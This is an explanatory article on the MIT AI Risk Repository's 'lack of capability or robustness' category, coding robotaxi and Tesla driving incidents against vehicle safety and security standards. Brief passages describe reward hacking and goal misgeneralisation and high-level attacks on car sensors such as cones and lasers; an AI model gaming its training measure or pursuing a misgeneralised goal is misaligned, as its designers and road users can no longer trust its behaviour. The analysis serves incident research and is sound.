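# Lack of capability or robustness as a category of AI incident, with automated driving as the example

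## What the category means and how an incident is coded

"Lack of capability or robustness" is category 7.3 in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a public catalogue of AI risks that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology maintain with several partner institutions. The category covers harm that occurs when an AI system cannot do its task, or usually does it well enough but fails when conditions change. A hospital program that puts patients in the wrong order for treatment can fall under it, as can a driverless car that hits something it should have avoided. An incident can belong to the category even if nobody attacked the system or intended harm.

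Automated driving is a good field for studying such failures because it produces records that few other uses of AI do: controlled tests, crash investigations, recall filings, and mandatory crash reports that analysts can compare with miles driven. Much of the vocabulary needed to read these records comes from the AI Incident Database, which collects events, and the MIT repository, which collects and sorts risks. The repository's categories are now also used to label events in the database.

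### What counts as an AI incident

The AI Incident Database is modeled on commercial aviation. The database's *Defining an “AI Incident”* credits much of that industry's safety to a shared archive of past accidents and incidents, and reports that deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. In aviation, an accident involves substantial damage or loss of life, while an incident only raises the risk of an accident. A small cockpit fire that the crew puts out quickly is an incident, but the same fire is an accident if it burns them. The AI database uses "incident" for both.

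*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an AI incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event to people ..." in which an AI system is implicated. The harm is "alleged" because the database records public allegations and does not rule on who is right. "Implicated" means that the system played an important role in the chain of events, though it need not be the only or main cause. Editors apply a but-for test, asking whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system.

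An event counts as near harm only if something outside the system prevented the harm, as when a robot behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power. If the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, the event usually does not count, because a built-in safeguard worked. Harm can be modest. A narrowly avoided collision or a corrected court filing may qualify, but ordinary annoyance and routine downtime do not. The database records a hazard that has not yet produced an event as an "issue", for example when a paper shows that a class of models is vulnerable to a theoretical attack.

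The database also separates incidents from reports, which are source documents. One incident may have many reports. When a regulator opens an investigation into a crash already on file, editors attach the notice to the existing incident.

Other organisations define incidents differently. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that no consensus definition of an AI "incident" had emerged by July 2025. Its working definition also includes both harm events and near misses, so the overlap is large, but totals from collections with different inclusion rules are not directly comparable.

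### How the MIT repository came about

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) compiled *The AI Risk Repository* because they found that the many existing lists of AI risks used the same words for different things and that none served as a common reference. They searched the literature systematically, followed citations in both directions and asked experts for suggestions. From 17,288 records, they identified 43 documents that proposed a classification of AI risks, and they copied each risk as the document presented it. The first version, in August 2024, held about 770 risks. *Repository Update* (MIT AI Risk Repository, 2025) announced a fourth version in December 2025, with more than 1,700 risks, and *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (MIT AI Risk Repository) gives the number of source frameworks as 74.

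Slattery and colleagues sorted the risks using a method called best-fit framework synthesis. Researchers choose the published classification that best suits their material, try to code the material with it, change the scheme wherever something does not fit, and repeat until the scheme stops changing. To classify risks by subject matter, the team began with a 2022 taxonomy by Weidinger and colleagues, which had six areas and covered only language models. Risks about the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems were among the most common that did not fit this taxonomy, so the team added a domain for them. This is now domain 7, which includes category 7.3.

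The result is two complementary taxonomies. The Domain Taxonomy sorts risks into seven domains and 24 subdomains by the kind of hazard or harm. The Causal Taxonomy records what caused the risk, whether the outcome was expected, and when it arose.

Both taxonomies were made to classify risks described in papers and reports, and they do not always fit actual events neatly. The labels in the AI Incident Database come from an automated process that Simon Mylius developed, according to the database's page for the MIT taxonomy, so any single label deserves some caution. According to the database's *List of taxonomies*, the people who contributed each scheme are responsible for it. The database's version of the MIT taxonomy has 23 subdomains because it lacks a later one on risks from several AI systems interacting, but its definition of 7.3 is the same as in MIT's version.

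### The definition, piece by piece

Category 7.3 covers AI systems that "fail to perform reliably or effectively under varying conditions". The definition adds that the resulting errors can have significant consequences, especially in critical applications or in "areas that require moral reasoning".

The phrase "reliably or effectively" covers both ineffective systems, which never manage the task, and unreliable ones, which may manage it nine times in ten. The category also seems to include systems that fail in all conditions alike, although "under varying conditions" could be read as excluding them. Its name includes lack of capability, and the longer description by Slattery and colleagues begins with systems that simply lack a skill. The phrase about significant consequences explains why such failures matter but sets no threshold, so the database's test for harm determines which failures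 count as incidents.

The definition is mostly technical, but it also treats moral reasoning as a skill that a system can lack. Slattery and colleagues give the example of a healthcare system that sets the order in which patients receive treatment. If the system cannot take account of justice and beneficence, its ordering may be technically effective but immoral. Driving incidents, such as a car hitting a parked truck, seldom involve a failure of moral reasoning.

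The same description lists four situations in which a system may fail:

- It lacks the skill for the task, or has it only in a poorly developed form.
- It meets data or conditions that its developers did not anticipate in training. Researchers call these "out of distribution".
- Its input contains unusual disturbances, whether from environmental noise, invalid data or an attacker's deliberate manipulation.
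- Its design contains an oversight, an undetected bug or some other error.

MIT files all four under one number, but for vehicles it helps to split the category in two. A capability failure occurs when the system cannot do something its deployment requires, even in ordinary conditions. A robustness failure occurs when the system does the task in ordinary conditions but fails when conditions vary. The hospital scheduler has a capability failure if it can never weigh fairness between patients. It has a robustness failure if it ranks patients well until an epidemic fills the wards with people unlike those in its training data, and then ranks them badly. In the first case, the hospital should not have bought the scheduler for this job, but in the second, the scheduler might be safe to use with a rule for when staff take over.

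Capability failures and robustness failures can be hard to tell apart. Slattery and colleagues note that some out-of-distribution failures happen because training never gave the system the necessary skill. In those cases, what looks like a robustness failure is a missing capability that easy conditions had hidden. Bugs and design errors can cause either kind of failure. The distinction depends largely on which conditions count as ordinary, and developers of automated vehicles have to define those conditions in writing.

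### Levels of automation and design limits

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels in its standard J3016. The levels differ mainly in what the person and the system each do while the feature is on.

| Level | What the system does | What the human does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Gives warnings or intervenes for a moment, as in emergency braking | Drives |
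| 1 | Steers or controls speed, not both | Does the rest and supervises |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Supervises at all times, ready to act at once |
| 3 | Does the whole driving task in limited conditions | May stop watching the road, but must take over on request |
| 4 | Does the whole driving task in limited conditions, and brings the car to a safe state without help | Nothing, while the system drives |
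| 5 | Does the whole driving task wherever a human driver could | Nothing |

The important division is between Levels 2 and 3. For the purpose of reading incident records, driver assistance means Level 2, where the car steers and keeps its speed but a human remains the driver throughout. An automated driving system (ADS) is a system at Level 3 or above, which does the whole driving task within its design limits without needing a human to watch the road. A level describes a feature in use rather than the whole car, so one vehicle can offer several. Levels also don't measure quality, and a Level 4 shuttle that drives slowly along a single private road may handle far fewer situations than a good Level 2 system on a motorway.

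The level of automation affects whose actions have to be explained after a crash. When a Level 2 car crashes, investigators have to explain both what the software did and why the person supervising it did not step in. If a Level 4 car crashes with nobody at the wheel, they have only the system, the company behind it and any other road users to consider.

A driving system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it is designed to work. A robotaxi's ODD might include certain city streets by day and night, up to a set speed, but exclude dense fog.

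The ODD provides the standard that the hospital example lacked. If a car cannot handle an everyday situation inside its ODD, such as an unprotected left turn in clear weather, it has a capability failure. If it usually makes the turn but fails in glare or heavy rain, which the ODD also includes, it has a robustness failure. Outside the ODD, the system should not have been driving, and an investigator has to ask why it was. The system may not have detected that it had left the ODD or, with driver assistance, the manufacturer may have relied on the driver to stay within it.

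### The three causal labels

Each incident receives a subdomain and causal labels for entity, intent and timing. Each causal label has an "other" option for ambiguous or unspecified cases.

Entity records the main cause. The label is "AI" when the harm arises from a decision or action of the AI system, and "human" when it arises from something people did. Slattery and colleagues count choosing poor training data, malicious design and improper use as human causes. They coded the cause as their sources presented it, without inferring more. If coders follow this rule strictly, an incident's label depends partly on how the press reported it.

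Intent has a narrower meaning here than in everyday speech. An outcome is intentional if it was an expected result of pursuing a goal and unintentional if it was an unexpected one, regardless of malice. A company that releases a system knowing it will fail in certain cases has arguably produced an expected outcome, even though it would much prefer the failures not to happen.

Timing separates what happens before deployment from what happens after it. Slattery and colleagues took this part of the scheme from a 2016 taxonomy by Roman Yampolskiy. He had not defined deployment, and they took it to mean use of a product by end users rather than just by developers. This definition suits software better than cars. A prototype carrying only company staff has no end users, but it shares the street with people who never agreed to take part in a test. If the definition is read literally, a crash involving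 that car is coded as pre-deployment.

In the research literature, unintentional acts by AI systems after deployment account for 15% of coded risks. Only deliberate human acts after deployment are more common, at 18%.

### A robotaxi in wet concrete

On 15 August 2023 a driverless car belonging to Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary, drove into a construction site on Golden Gate Avenue in San Francisco. After a short distance its front wheels sank into freshly poured concrete and it could not move, according to *Cruise AV Robotaxi Gets Stuck In Wet Concrete In San Francisco* (Mihalascu, 2023). Nobody was inside, as Jalopnik's *A Robotaxi Drove Itself Into Wet Cement On A Construction Site* and Gizmodo both reported, and Cruise workers later recovered the car. A spokeswoman for the city's public works department said that workers had cordoned off the section with cones and stood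 at either end with flags, and that the road would need repaving at Cruise's expense (Autoblog, 2023). Cruise gave Autoblog no explanation, stating only that the car had "entered a construction area and stopped in wet concrete."

This qualifies as an AI incident under the database's definition, which does not require proof of a defect. It is a specific event with a known place and date. It caused a small amount of property damage, since somebody had to relay the road surface. It also meets the but-for test, because no human was driving and the car would not have been in the concrete without the automated driving system.

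Subdomain 7.3 fits on a plain reading, because the car's task was to drive through the city without damaging things, and it failed to do so on a street under repair. It is harder to settle whether the failure was one of capability or robustness. Roadworks change the condition of an otherwise ordinary street, which points to robustness. But if the software had no way to tell wet concrete from a finished road, or to understand a worker with a flag, then it lacked a capability that city driving requires. A resident who photographed the car guessed that it had mistaken the concrete for a road, but Cruise published nothing that would help test this guess. OECD's *Cruise Robotaxi AI Failures Lead to Crashes and Regulatory Crackdown* (2023), a machine-written entry in the organisation's incident monitor, lists the event among AI failures but adds no evidence about the mechanism.

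The causal labels are easier to assign. Entity is AI, because the driving system chose the path. If Cruise had disclosed that an employee sent the car down a street the company knew to be closed, "human" would have been the better label. Intent is unintentional, because getting stuck was an unexpected result of driving a route. Timing is post-deployment, because Cruise was running a taxi service for the public, even though this car carried no passenger.

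An editor could reasonably consider three other subdomains before settling on 7.3.

Subdomain 2.2 covers security vulnerabilities and attacks, meaning weaknesses that someone can exploit to gain access to a system or manipulate it into unsafe behaviour. Nothing in the accounts of the event points to an attacker. However, 2.2 and 7.3 overlap, because the long description of 7.3 also includes an attacker's deliberate manipulation of the input. If a prankster had moved the cones to guide the car into the concrete, both descriptions would apply. Slattery and colleagues file a risk that fits several subdomains under the most relevant one, which in that case would be 2.2 because a deliberate attack started the chain of events.

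Overreliance and unsafe use, number 5.1, concerns users who trust a system beyond its actual abilities. The Cruise car was empty, so it had no user. Cruise itself arguably relied too heavily on its software when it sent the car out without a driver, but the definition is about users, and extending it to operators would put almost every driverless incident in 5.1. If a driver in a Level 2 car had been watching a film while the car steered into the same concrete, overreliance would be a serious candidate, and the coder would choose between the two labels by deciding which failure was more important.

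The remaining subdomain to consider is 7.1, AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values. It covers systems whose behaviour serves a different objective from the one their designers intended, not every malfunction that conflicts with somebody's goals. This can happen through reward hacking, where a system scores well on its training measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture, or through goal misgeneralisation, where it learns an objective that matched the intended one in training but departs from it elsewhere. Photographs of Cruise's car stuck in concrete cannot rule out misgeneralisation, which may look the same as a robustness failure from outside. But coding the incident as 7.1 makes a stronger claim, which would need evidence from the car's logs or its training. Without such evidence, 7.3 is the better code because it assumes less.

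A few days earlier, a group of Cruise cars had stopped in traffic and blocked a busy San Francisco street. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 595* records that the stoppage was attributed to wireless connectivity problems, which a nearby festival had made worse. This incident is harder to code. It could be filed under 7.3 as a design oversight, since a driverless car ought to cope with a lost connection. Or the driving software may have been capable enough, and something else failed. Engineering standards for road vehicles separate these possibilities more carefully than the MIT definition does.

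### The size of the category

On 26 July 2026, the MIT page of the AI Incident Database showed 253 of the 988 labelled incidents, about a quarter, under 7.3. This made 7.3 the largest subdomain, ahead of fraud, scams and targeted manipulation with 193. Domain 7 had 261 incidents in total, so its other subdomains, including misaligned goals and dangerous capabilities, had only eight combined.

The proportions are quite different in the literature, where 9% of the risks that Slattery and colleagues extracted concern lack of capability or robustness and 7% concern AI pursuing its own goals. The gap must be partly because systems that fail at their tasks are common, while documented harm from misaligned goals has so far been rare. It is probably also because outsiders can more easily see failures of capability. Anyone with a phone can photograph a car stuck in concrete, but journalists seldom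 have the access needed to establish that a system had the wrong objective.

The 253 incidents are only those that people reported, so the figure doesn't measure risk. A driverless car stuck in San Francisco makes national news, but a bad treatment schedule in a hospital may never reach a reporter. The figure also doesn't account for exposure, the amount of use in which harm could have occurred, which for vehicles is usually measured in miles driven. If the number of driving incidents doubled in a year, the software might have become worse, or companies might have put twice as many cars on the road.

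## Telling a capability failure from a fault, a misuse and an attack

A driverless car may stop in the middle of a street because its software met something it could not handle, a part failed, somebody used the car in a way its makers ruled out, or somebody stopped it on purpose. These cases can look the same to a bystander, but the remedy depends on the cause. Retraining a model, for example, will not fix a loose cable. AI researchers and vehicle engineers have drawn the boundaries between these causes in different places, and category 7.3 crosses several of those boundaries.

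### What it means for an AI system not to work

Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* that AI policy often takes for granted that the product works at all, which they call the functionality assumption. Fairness researchers, for example, often ask how much accuracy to give up to treat groups equally, which presumes that the system was accurate without fairness constraints. Auditors of hiring software check how often it selects people from protected groups, but rarely mention whether anyone validated its predictions. A right to an explanation rests on the same assumption, since advice on how to get a better score is useful only if the score means something.

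The paper acknowledges exceptions, including the US Food and Drug Administration's guidelines for AI in medical devices, which emphasise performance. It puts functionality first because a regulator has to weigh a working product's benefits against its costs, whereas a product that does not work leaves little to weigh and should not be on the market.

The 2022 paper described fears about loss of control as extremely premature and worries about misuse as relying on hype, because both presuppose highly competent systems. That position is harder to defend now. But the advice to check first whether a product works doesn't depend on it, since a very capable model can still be bad at the job somebody buys it for.

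It is hard to define when an AI system "works". Fitness for the intended use is an inadequate definition because some intended uses are impossible. A product that lives up to the vendor's claims may still not solve the buyer's problem, because the vendor chose the specification. Meeting the expectations of everyone affected is too broad a definition, because it brings in almost every ethical concern about AI. Raji and colleagues therefore started from failures. They selected 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which the technology itself had failed, out of a public repository of more than 800 AI controversies, then tagged and regrouped them until they had a stable set of failure types.

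| Group | Types of failure | An example they give |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Impossible tasks | Conceptually impossible; practically impossible | Software that claims to infer criminality from a face |
| Engineering failures | Design; implementation; missing safety features | A smoke alarm that an accidental wave of the hand could switch off |
| Post-deployment failures | Robustness issues; adversarial attacks; unanticipated interactions | Police running face searches on unsuitable photographs |
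| Communication failures | Falsified or overstated capabilities; misrepresented capabilities | A "human-level" translation claim that outside researchers debunked |

Impossible tasks are the clearest capability failures, and many design failures are capability failures too. Robustness issues fall under the other half of 7.3, as when an image classifier handles artificial distortions in a test but fails when the lighting or pose changes in real use. Communication failures have no obvious place in 7.3, because the error is in what a salesperson told the customer. They are closer to overreliance (subdomain 5.1), which the seller's claims encourage.

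Two of the paper's classifications matter for vehicles. It places fatal crashes involving Uber and Tesla cars under missing safety features, treating the lack of safeguards as more serious than the software's failure to detect a pedestrian or a truck. A coder who looked only at the detection error would have chosen a different category. The paper also lists failure under adversarial attack as a functional failure, alongside robustness issues, so the presence of an attacker does not excuse the product. This makes sense from a buyer's point of view, because a face-recognition lock that opens for a printed mask is a poor lock.

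The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) reproduced this classification in its discussion of general-purpose AI, so it has had some influence beyond the original paper. However, the cases came from journalists' reports and were chosen because the technology had failed, so they show the range of things that go wrong but not how often each one happens.

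### Causes that outsiders can only infer

Sorting a failure by type requires some knowledge of what happened inside the system, which public reports seldom provide. Pittaras and McGregor (2022) designed the Goals, Methods and Failures scheme around this problem in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*. The scheme labels each event in the AI Incident Database with the system's purpose, the technology it used, and the technical causes of the harm. These causes include "distributional bias" and "concept drift", where the relationship that a model learned changes after training.

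An annotator begins with the system's goal, which is nearly always clear from the news, and looks up earlier incidents involving systems with the same goal. The methods used in those incidents suggest which technology this one probably used. The goal and method together narrow down the plausible causes, and people with technical knowledge choose among them. Each label is marked "known" if it is nearly certain, or "potential" if it is only more likely than usual. Annotators link labels to passages in the reports and explain their reasoning in comments.

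In the first batch of 41 incidents, 48.68% of annotations were "known" and 51.32% "potential". These figures cover goals and methods as well as causes, and the known share for causes alone was probably lower. The average incident had 1.20 goals, 2.43 methods and 3.78 failure causes. If all the goals were "known", only about 39% of the method and cause annotations could have been "known" too. The batch was small and the paper describes the work as early, but even experts were evidently inferring much of what they recorded.

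The figure of 3.78 causes per incident also suggests that a single incident often has several causes. Cruise's car in the wet concrete would get a "known" goal, since it was clearly meant to drive itself. The resident's guess that it mistook the concrete for road could be a "potential" cause at most, and another annotator might add a missing rule about workers with flags. MIT's single subdomain label replaces all of this with one number and omits the level of confidence.

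In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) separate schemes that record why an incident happened from schemes that record what harm it did. They place Goals, Methods and Failures and MIT's causal labels in the first group, and MIT's domains in the second. They think a database can usefully hold several schemes because each records something different, although none yet covers the whole AI Incident Database. Category 7.3 fits this division badly because it is listed among the domains, but lack of capability is a reason for harm rather than a harm like a privacy breach. This is one source of its overlap with neighbouring categories.

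### What the vehicle standards cover

An automated car may fail to see a truck parked across its lane because a corroded connector cut the camera feed, because low sun washed out the truck's white side even though the camera was working perfectly, or because someone pointed a laser at the lens. In all three cases the software gets no usable picture of the truck, but a different engineering standard deals with each.

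The corroded connector falls under ISO 26262, the International Organization for Standardization's standard on functional safety, first published in 2011 and revised in 2018. Functional safety means protection from hazards that arise when electrical and electronic systems malfunction, that is, when they fail or behave in ways their design did not intend. The standard describes how a fault (the corrosion) leads to an error (a missing or false value inside the system) and then to a failure (the camera no longer does its job). Some hardware failures are random, and engineers can estimate their rate. Other failures are systematic, meaning they follow from a mistake in design or manufacture and will recur until somebody corrects it. Software bugs are systematic, so code that does something other than what its designers specified also counts as broken under this standard.

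The low-sun case falls under ISO 21448 (2022), the standard for "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. It covers cases where every part does what it should but the car is still dangerous because of a functional insufficiency. An insufficiency of specification means that the developers' account of how the car should behave is incomplete or wrong. For example, a developer might never have considered that a worker's flag can overrule a green light. An insufficiency of performance means that the specification is fine but the technology cannot meet it, as when a camera has too little dynamic range for sunset.

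An insufficiency can stay hidden for years, because it leads to hazardous behaviour only when a scenario contains a triggering condition, such as the sun at a particular angle behind a pale truck. Whether anyone gets hurt then depends on the rest of the scene, including the car's speed and whether other people can get out of its way. An investigator working with this standard needs to find both the insufficiency and the triggering condition, because naming only the position of the sun makes an accident sound like bad luck.

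ISO 21448 arranges driving scenarios in a grid:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known | Area 1: the car handles it, and the developers know this | Area 2: the developers know that it causes trouble |
| Unknown | Area 4: the car would handle it, but nobody has checked | Area 3: it would cause trouble, and nobody has found out |

Developers try to shrink both hazardous areas, the known (Area 2) and the unknown (Area 3). Testing moves scenarios from Area 3 to Area 2 by discovering them. A redesign or a narrower operational design domain can then move them to Area 1. Nobody can measure Area 3 directly, because it consists of whatever the developers have missed, so they have to argue that little of it remains. A crash may reveal an Area 3 scenario, or it may result from an Area 2 scenario that the company considered rare enough to accept. Investigators therefore have good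 reason to ask what the company knew before the crash.

The standard also covers misuse that a manufacturer could reasonably foresee, such as a driver who stops paying attention. It excludes cybersecurity threats and what it calls feature abuse, meaning deliberate acts that clearly violate the intended use.

ISO/SAE 21434, a standard published in 2021, covers attacks. Engineers who follow it list what they need to protect, describe the damage that could result, and trace attack paths, which the standard defines as sets of deliberate actions. They then rate how feasible each path is and how much harm it could do. The laser example fits this approach because a person chose the target. But the standard concentrates on the car's electrical and electronic systems, and it is less clear how far it extends to someone who only changes what the car's sensors detect, without touching the car.

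### Matching the standards to MIT's labels

These standards are meant to prevent hazards in one kind of machine, while MIT's researchers sorted published risks from all kinds of AI. The standards' categories therefore match MIT's only approximately.

| Cause of the event | Standard | Nearest MIT subdomain | Usual entity and intent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hardware or code departs from its design | ISO 26262 | 7.3 if the AI system failed; possibly none for a purely mechanical defect | AI or human, unintentional |
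| Everything works as designed, but the design or performance falls short | ISO 21448 | 7.3 | AI, unintentional |
| A user misuses the system in a foreseeable way | ISO 21448 | 5.1, overreliance and unsafe use | Human, unintentional |
| Someone deliberately manipulates the system | ISO/SAE 21434 | 2.2, security vulnerabilities and attacks | Human, intentional |

Category 7.3 covers undetected bugs as well as functional insufficiency. A vehicle engineer would file those bugs under ISO 26262, so an analyst who counted 7.3 incidents to measure SOTIF problems would include some ordinary malfunctions. If the automated driving system commanded the right braking but a brake line had snapped, the AI may not have played an important enough role for the event to be an AI incident. But if the car had a warning of low brake pressure and kept driving at full speed, category 7.3 becomes plausible.

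Machine learning makes it harder to tell whether a failure falls under ISO 26262 or ISO 21448. A malfunction is a departure from the design, but developers do not specify in detail what a pedestrian looks like. They train a neural network on many examples, from which it forms its own criteria. If the network then misses a pedestrian in a long coat, the miss could count either as a departure from its specification ("detect pedestrians") or as the best performance its training allowed. Engineers usually treat such a miss as a performance insufficiency. This is sensible, since no repair would restore the network to a correct earlier state, but it is partly a convention.

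### Two meanings of "intentional"

Computer security researchers sort AI failures mainly by whether there was an opponent. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), by researchers at Microsoft and Harvard, defines an intentional failure as one caused by an "active adversary" who wants to subvert the system. The adversary may want to make it misclassify something, recover private training data or steal the algorithm. An unintentional failure occurs when a system "produces a formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". The researchers wanted to give lawyers and policymakers one vocabulary for both kinds of failure, since earlier schemes had mostly treated them separately.

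Their intentional list has 11 kinds of attack. As *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) notes, one of these is the adversarial example in the physical domain, which covers an object altered to fool a camera. For the unintentional half, *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) gives four examples with particular relevance to deep learning and reinforcement learning:

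- Reward hacking, one of the routes to misaligned goals in 7.1.
- Side effects, where it disturbs something else on the way to its goal.
- Distributional shift, where conditions in use differ from those in training.
- Natural adversarial examples, which are ordinary inputs that defeat a model although nobody altered them.

"Formally correct but completely unsafe" is close to functional insufficiency, because in both cases nothing has broken. The phrase leaves little room for a corroded connector or an ordinary coding error. *Key Considerations* lists coding errors, ambiguous requirements and inadequate testing as faults that can enter any software project, separately from failures specific to machine learning. Among Microsoft's unintentional failures, distributional shift best matches a robustness failure in 7.3, while a coder would lean towards 7.1 for reward hacking. Microsoft's unintentional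 category is therefore broader than 7.3 in that it includes reward hacking, but narrower in that it hardly covers ordinary faults.

The word "intentional" also changes meaning between schemes. In the Microsoft scheme, Kumar and colleagues use it for an adversary's purpose, while MIT's scheme requires only an expected outcome. If a company programs its cars to break a traffic rule, there is no adversary, so any resulting failure is unintentional under the Microsoft scheme but intentional under MIT's. Anyone who merges datasets from the two schemes by matching this word will get wrong totals.

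*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) covers only attacks. It is the March 2025 edition of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy, known as AI 100-2. According to the summary in *Securing AI Systems* (2025), it divides attacks first by whether the target is a predictive or a generative system, then by the attacker's objective: to make the system unavailable, corrupt its outputs, extract private information, misuse it, or compromise its supply chain. *Securing AI Systems* describes the resulting overlaps as confusing for practitioners and favors sorting attacks by technical method.

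The attacker's objective is still useful for coding an incident because it prompts the coder to look for evidence of an attacker. Aiming a laser at a camera to hide a truck attacks the integrity of the car's perception, while using the same laser to make the car end its trip and park attacks its availability. NIST's scheme does not cover events without an attacker, even if the error is similar.

The word "adversarial" can describe a failure that involved no attacker. *Developing a Taxonomy of Elements Adversarial to Autonomous Vehicles* (Saffary, Inampudi and Siegel, 2024) uses it for anything that may contribute to a failure of automation. Its 15 classes cover failed sensors, poor maintenance and the driver's state of mind as well as software threats. This breadth suits the paper's purpose of generating difficult scenarios for training and testing, where it matters little whether an obstacle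 is there through malice or neglect. A reader who took the paper's "adversarial events" to be attacks would badly overestimate how often people attack cars.

### Attackers inside the robustness category

Many of the frameworks behind MIT's categories treat robustness as one property, the ability to keep working when input changes, regardless of who or what changed it. Slattery and colleagues quote an extracted risk, "Resilience against adversarial attacks and distribution shift", that groups sabotage with conditions such as a snowstorm. Their own description of 7.3 covers both, while their description of 2.2 also names perturbations that deceive a model into giving the wrong output. From the text alone, a coder could classify a doctored road sign under either 7.3 or 2.2.

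The coded risks in the March 2026 version of their database show how the team handled this in practice.

| | 7.3, lack of capability or robustness | 2.2, security vulnerabilities and attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intentional | 5% | 75% |
| Unintentional | 72% | 14% |
| Intent unclear or mixed | 23% | 11% |
| Main cause human | 18% | 78% |
| Main cause AI | 66% | 5% |

Only 1% of the risks in 7.3 are coded as human-caused and intentional, as a typical attack would be, compared with 69% of those in 2.2. So the two subdomains overlap little in the coded data, even though their definitions overlap a lot. Coders seem to have put most attacks in 2.2 and kept 7.3 for failures that nobody intended.

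The separation is less clean than the 1% suggests, because 23% of 7.3 risks have no clear intent, and these may well include entries that mention both attackers and accidents. Intent alone also doesn't decide the subdomain. About 14% of the risks in 2.2 are unintentional, perhaps because a programmer can leave a security hole by mistake. Slattery and colleagues have not yet tested whether independent users of their taxonomies would assign the same codes. The percentages come from one team's coding of published risks, and people labelling real incidents might classify them differently.

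### Four questions for a coder

The distinctions in the standards and the security taxonomies reduce to a short procedure for a driving incident:

1. **Did anyone aim at the error?** If somebody acted in order to make the system fail, the event is an attack. The best labels are 2.2, human and intentional.
2. **Was a part broken?** This includes code that departed from its specification. If the broken part belonged to the automated driving system, or if the system should have coped with the breakage, 7.3 can still apply. Otherwise the event may be an ordinary vehicle defect.
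3. **Was the system in use outside its stated limits?** If a user took it there, 5.1 is a strong candidate. If an automated driving system left its operational design domain without noticing, the failure to notice belongs in 7.3.
4. **Had the developers designed the behaviour?** If the system did what they wanted it to do in that situation, the harm comes from a human decision with an expected outcome, and 7.3 is a poor fit.

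If the answer to all four questions is no, the incident is a functional insufficiency and belongs in 7.3. The coder can then use the operational design domain to decide whether it was a capability failure or a robustness failure. After a yes, the coder should still answer the remaining questions, since more than one answer can be yes. It also helps to mark every answer as "known" or "potential", using Pittaras and McGregor's labels, because a "no" is weak if it only means that nobody reported otherwise.

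The group of Cruise cars that blocked a San Francisco street when they lost their wireless connection is a useful first test case. Nobody appears to have tried to cause the error. The network was overloaded, but no report identified a broken part in the cars, and they were on streets where Cruise ran its service. The last question is harder to answer, because Cruise's engineers may well have told the cars to stop if they lost contact, though they surely did not want a whole group to stop together and block a street. The question has to be about the harmful behaviour in its actual setting. A stopping rule that works for one car during a brief loss of signal, but not for a group of cars in a festival crowd, shows a gap in the specification. That points to 7.3, with the cause marked "potential".

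### Traffic cones on robotaxis

In July 2023 activists from the group Safe Street Rebel began placing traffic cones on the bonnets of robotaxis in San Francisco. They were protesting against plans to let Cruise and Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, expand their paid services. A car with a cone on its bonnet would typically switch on its hazard lights and stay where it was until someone removed the cone. Waymo called the tactic vandalism.

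The answer to the first question is clearly yes. The activists wanted the cars to stop and chose the cone because it stopped them, so the causal labels are human and intentional. In NIST's terms, they attacked availability without access to the software. Subdomain 2.2 fits if a stationary car in a traffic lane counts as unsafe behaviour.

The developers probably wanted the car to stop when something unexplained covers part of its view. If so, a safeguard worked as designed. Under the AI Incident Database's rule on built-in safeguards, using a cone to immobilise an empty car at the kerb might not count as an incident, but it might if the car blocked a bus lane or an ambulance.

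The protests arguably fit 7.3 as well, because a human driver would get out and move the cone, while the robotaxi couldn't remove it and often needed a person to come and help. If the wind had blown a cone onto the bonnet, being unable to remove it would be an ordinary capability failure. The procedure still gives 2.2 as the main label, because the activists started the chain of events. But an engineer at Waymo who read only that label might miss the more useful finding that a light plastic object could put the car out of service.

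### Tesla's rolling stops

In October 2020 Tesla began giving some customers Full Self-Driving Beta, a driver-assistance system despite its name. One setting let the car roll through a junction with stop signs on every approach at up to 5.6 miles per hour (about 9 km/h), but only under certain conditions, such as when it detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. After meetings with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US vehicle-safety regulator, Tesla recalled 53,822 cars in early 2022 and disabled the feature with a software update. The company said it knew of no crashes or injuries from the feature.

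Nobody attacked these cars, nothing in them was broken, and drivers were using the feature as Tesla offered it. The classification therefore depends on the fourth question, and here Tesla had programmed the behaviour and specified the maximum speed for it. MIT's causal labels should be "human" and "intentional", where "intentional" means that Tesla intended the rolling stop, not that it intended to hurt anyone.

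No MIT subdomain fits well. The cars could stop, so 7.3, lack of capability, would be misleading. Subdomain 7.1, misaligned goals, doesn't fit either, because the software did what its designers intended. An editor might consider 6.4, competitive dynamics, but would need evidence that competition pushed Tesla into the decision. The recall records a hazard but no harmful event, so it is closer to what the AI Incident Database calls an "issue" than to an incident.

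The case fits more easily under ISO 21448. The standard is about whether the intended behaviour is safe, so a specification that tells a car to roll past a stop sign is arguably insufficient, whether its writers overlooked the danger or accepted it. A vehicle engineer and an MIT coder could therefore agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the software had an insufficiency.

The rolling stop would be harder to classify if a car had failed to detect a cyclist and rolled into her path. The decision not to stop would still be a design choice, but the failure to detect her would be a performance insufficiency, and a full stop might have prevented the collision. Both labels would be correct, and a record that allowed only one would omit part of the explanation.

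### A driver who ignores warnings

In a hypothetical case, the driver of a Level 2 car on a motorway has been looking at a phone. The car flashes a message, then sounds a chime, then repeats the chime. The driver does nothing. The lane markings split at an exit, the system follows the wrong line, and the car hits the barrier between the lanes.

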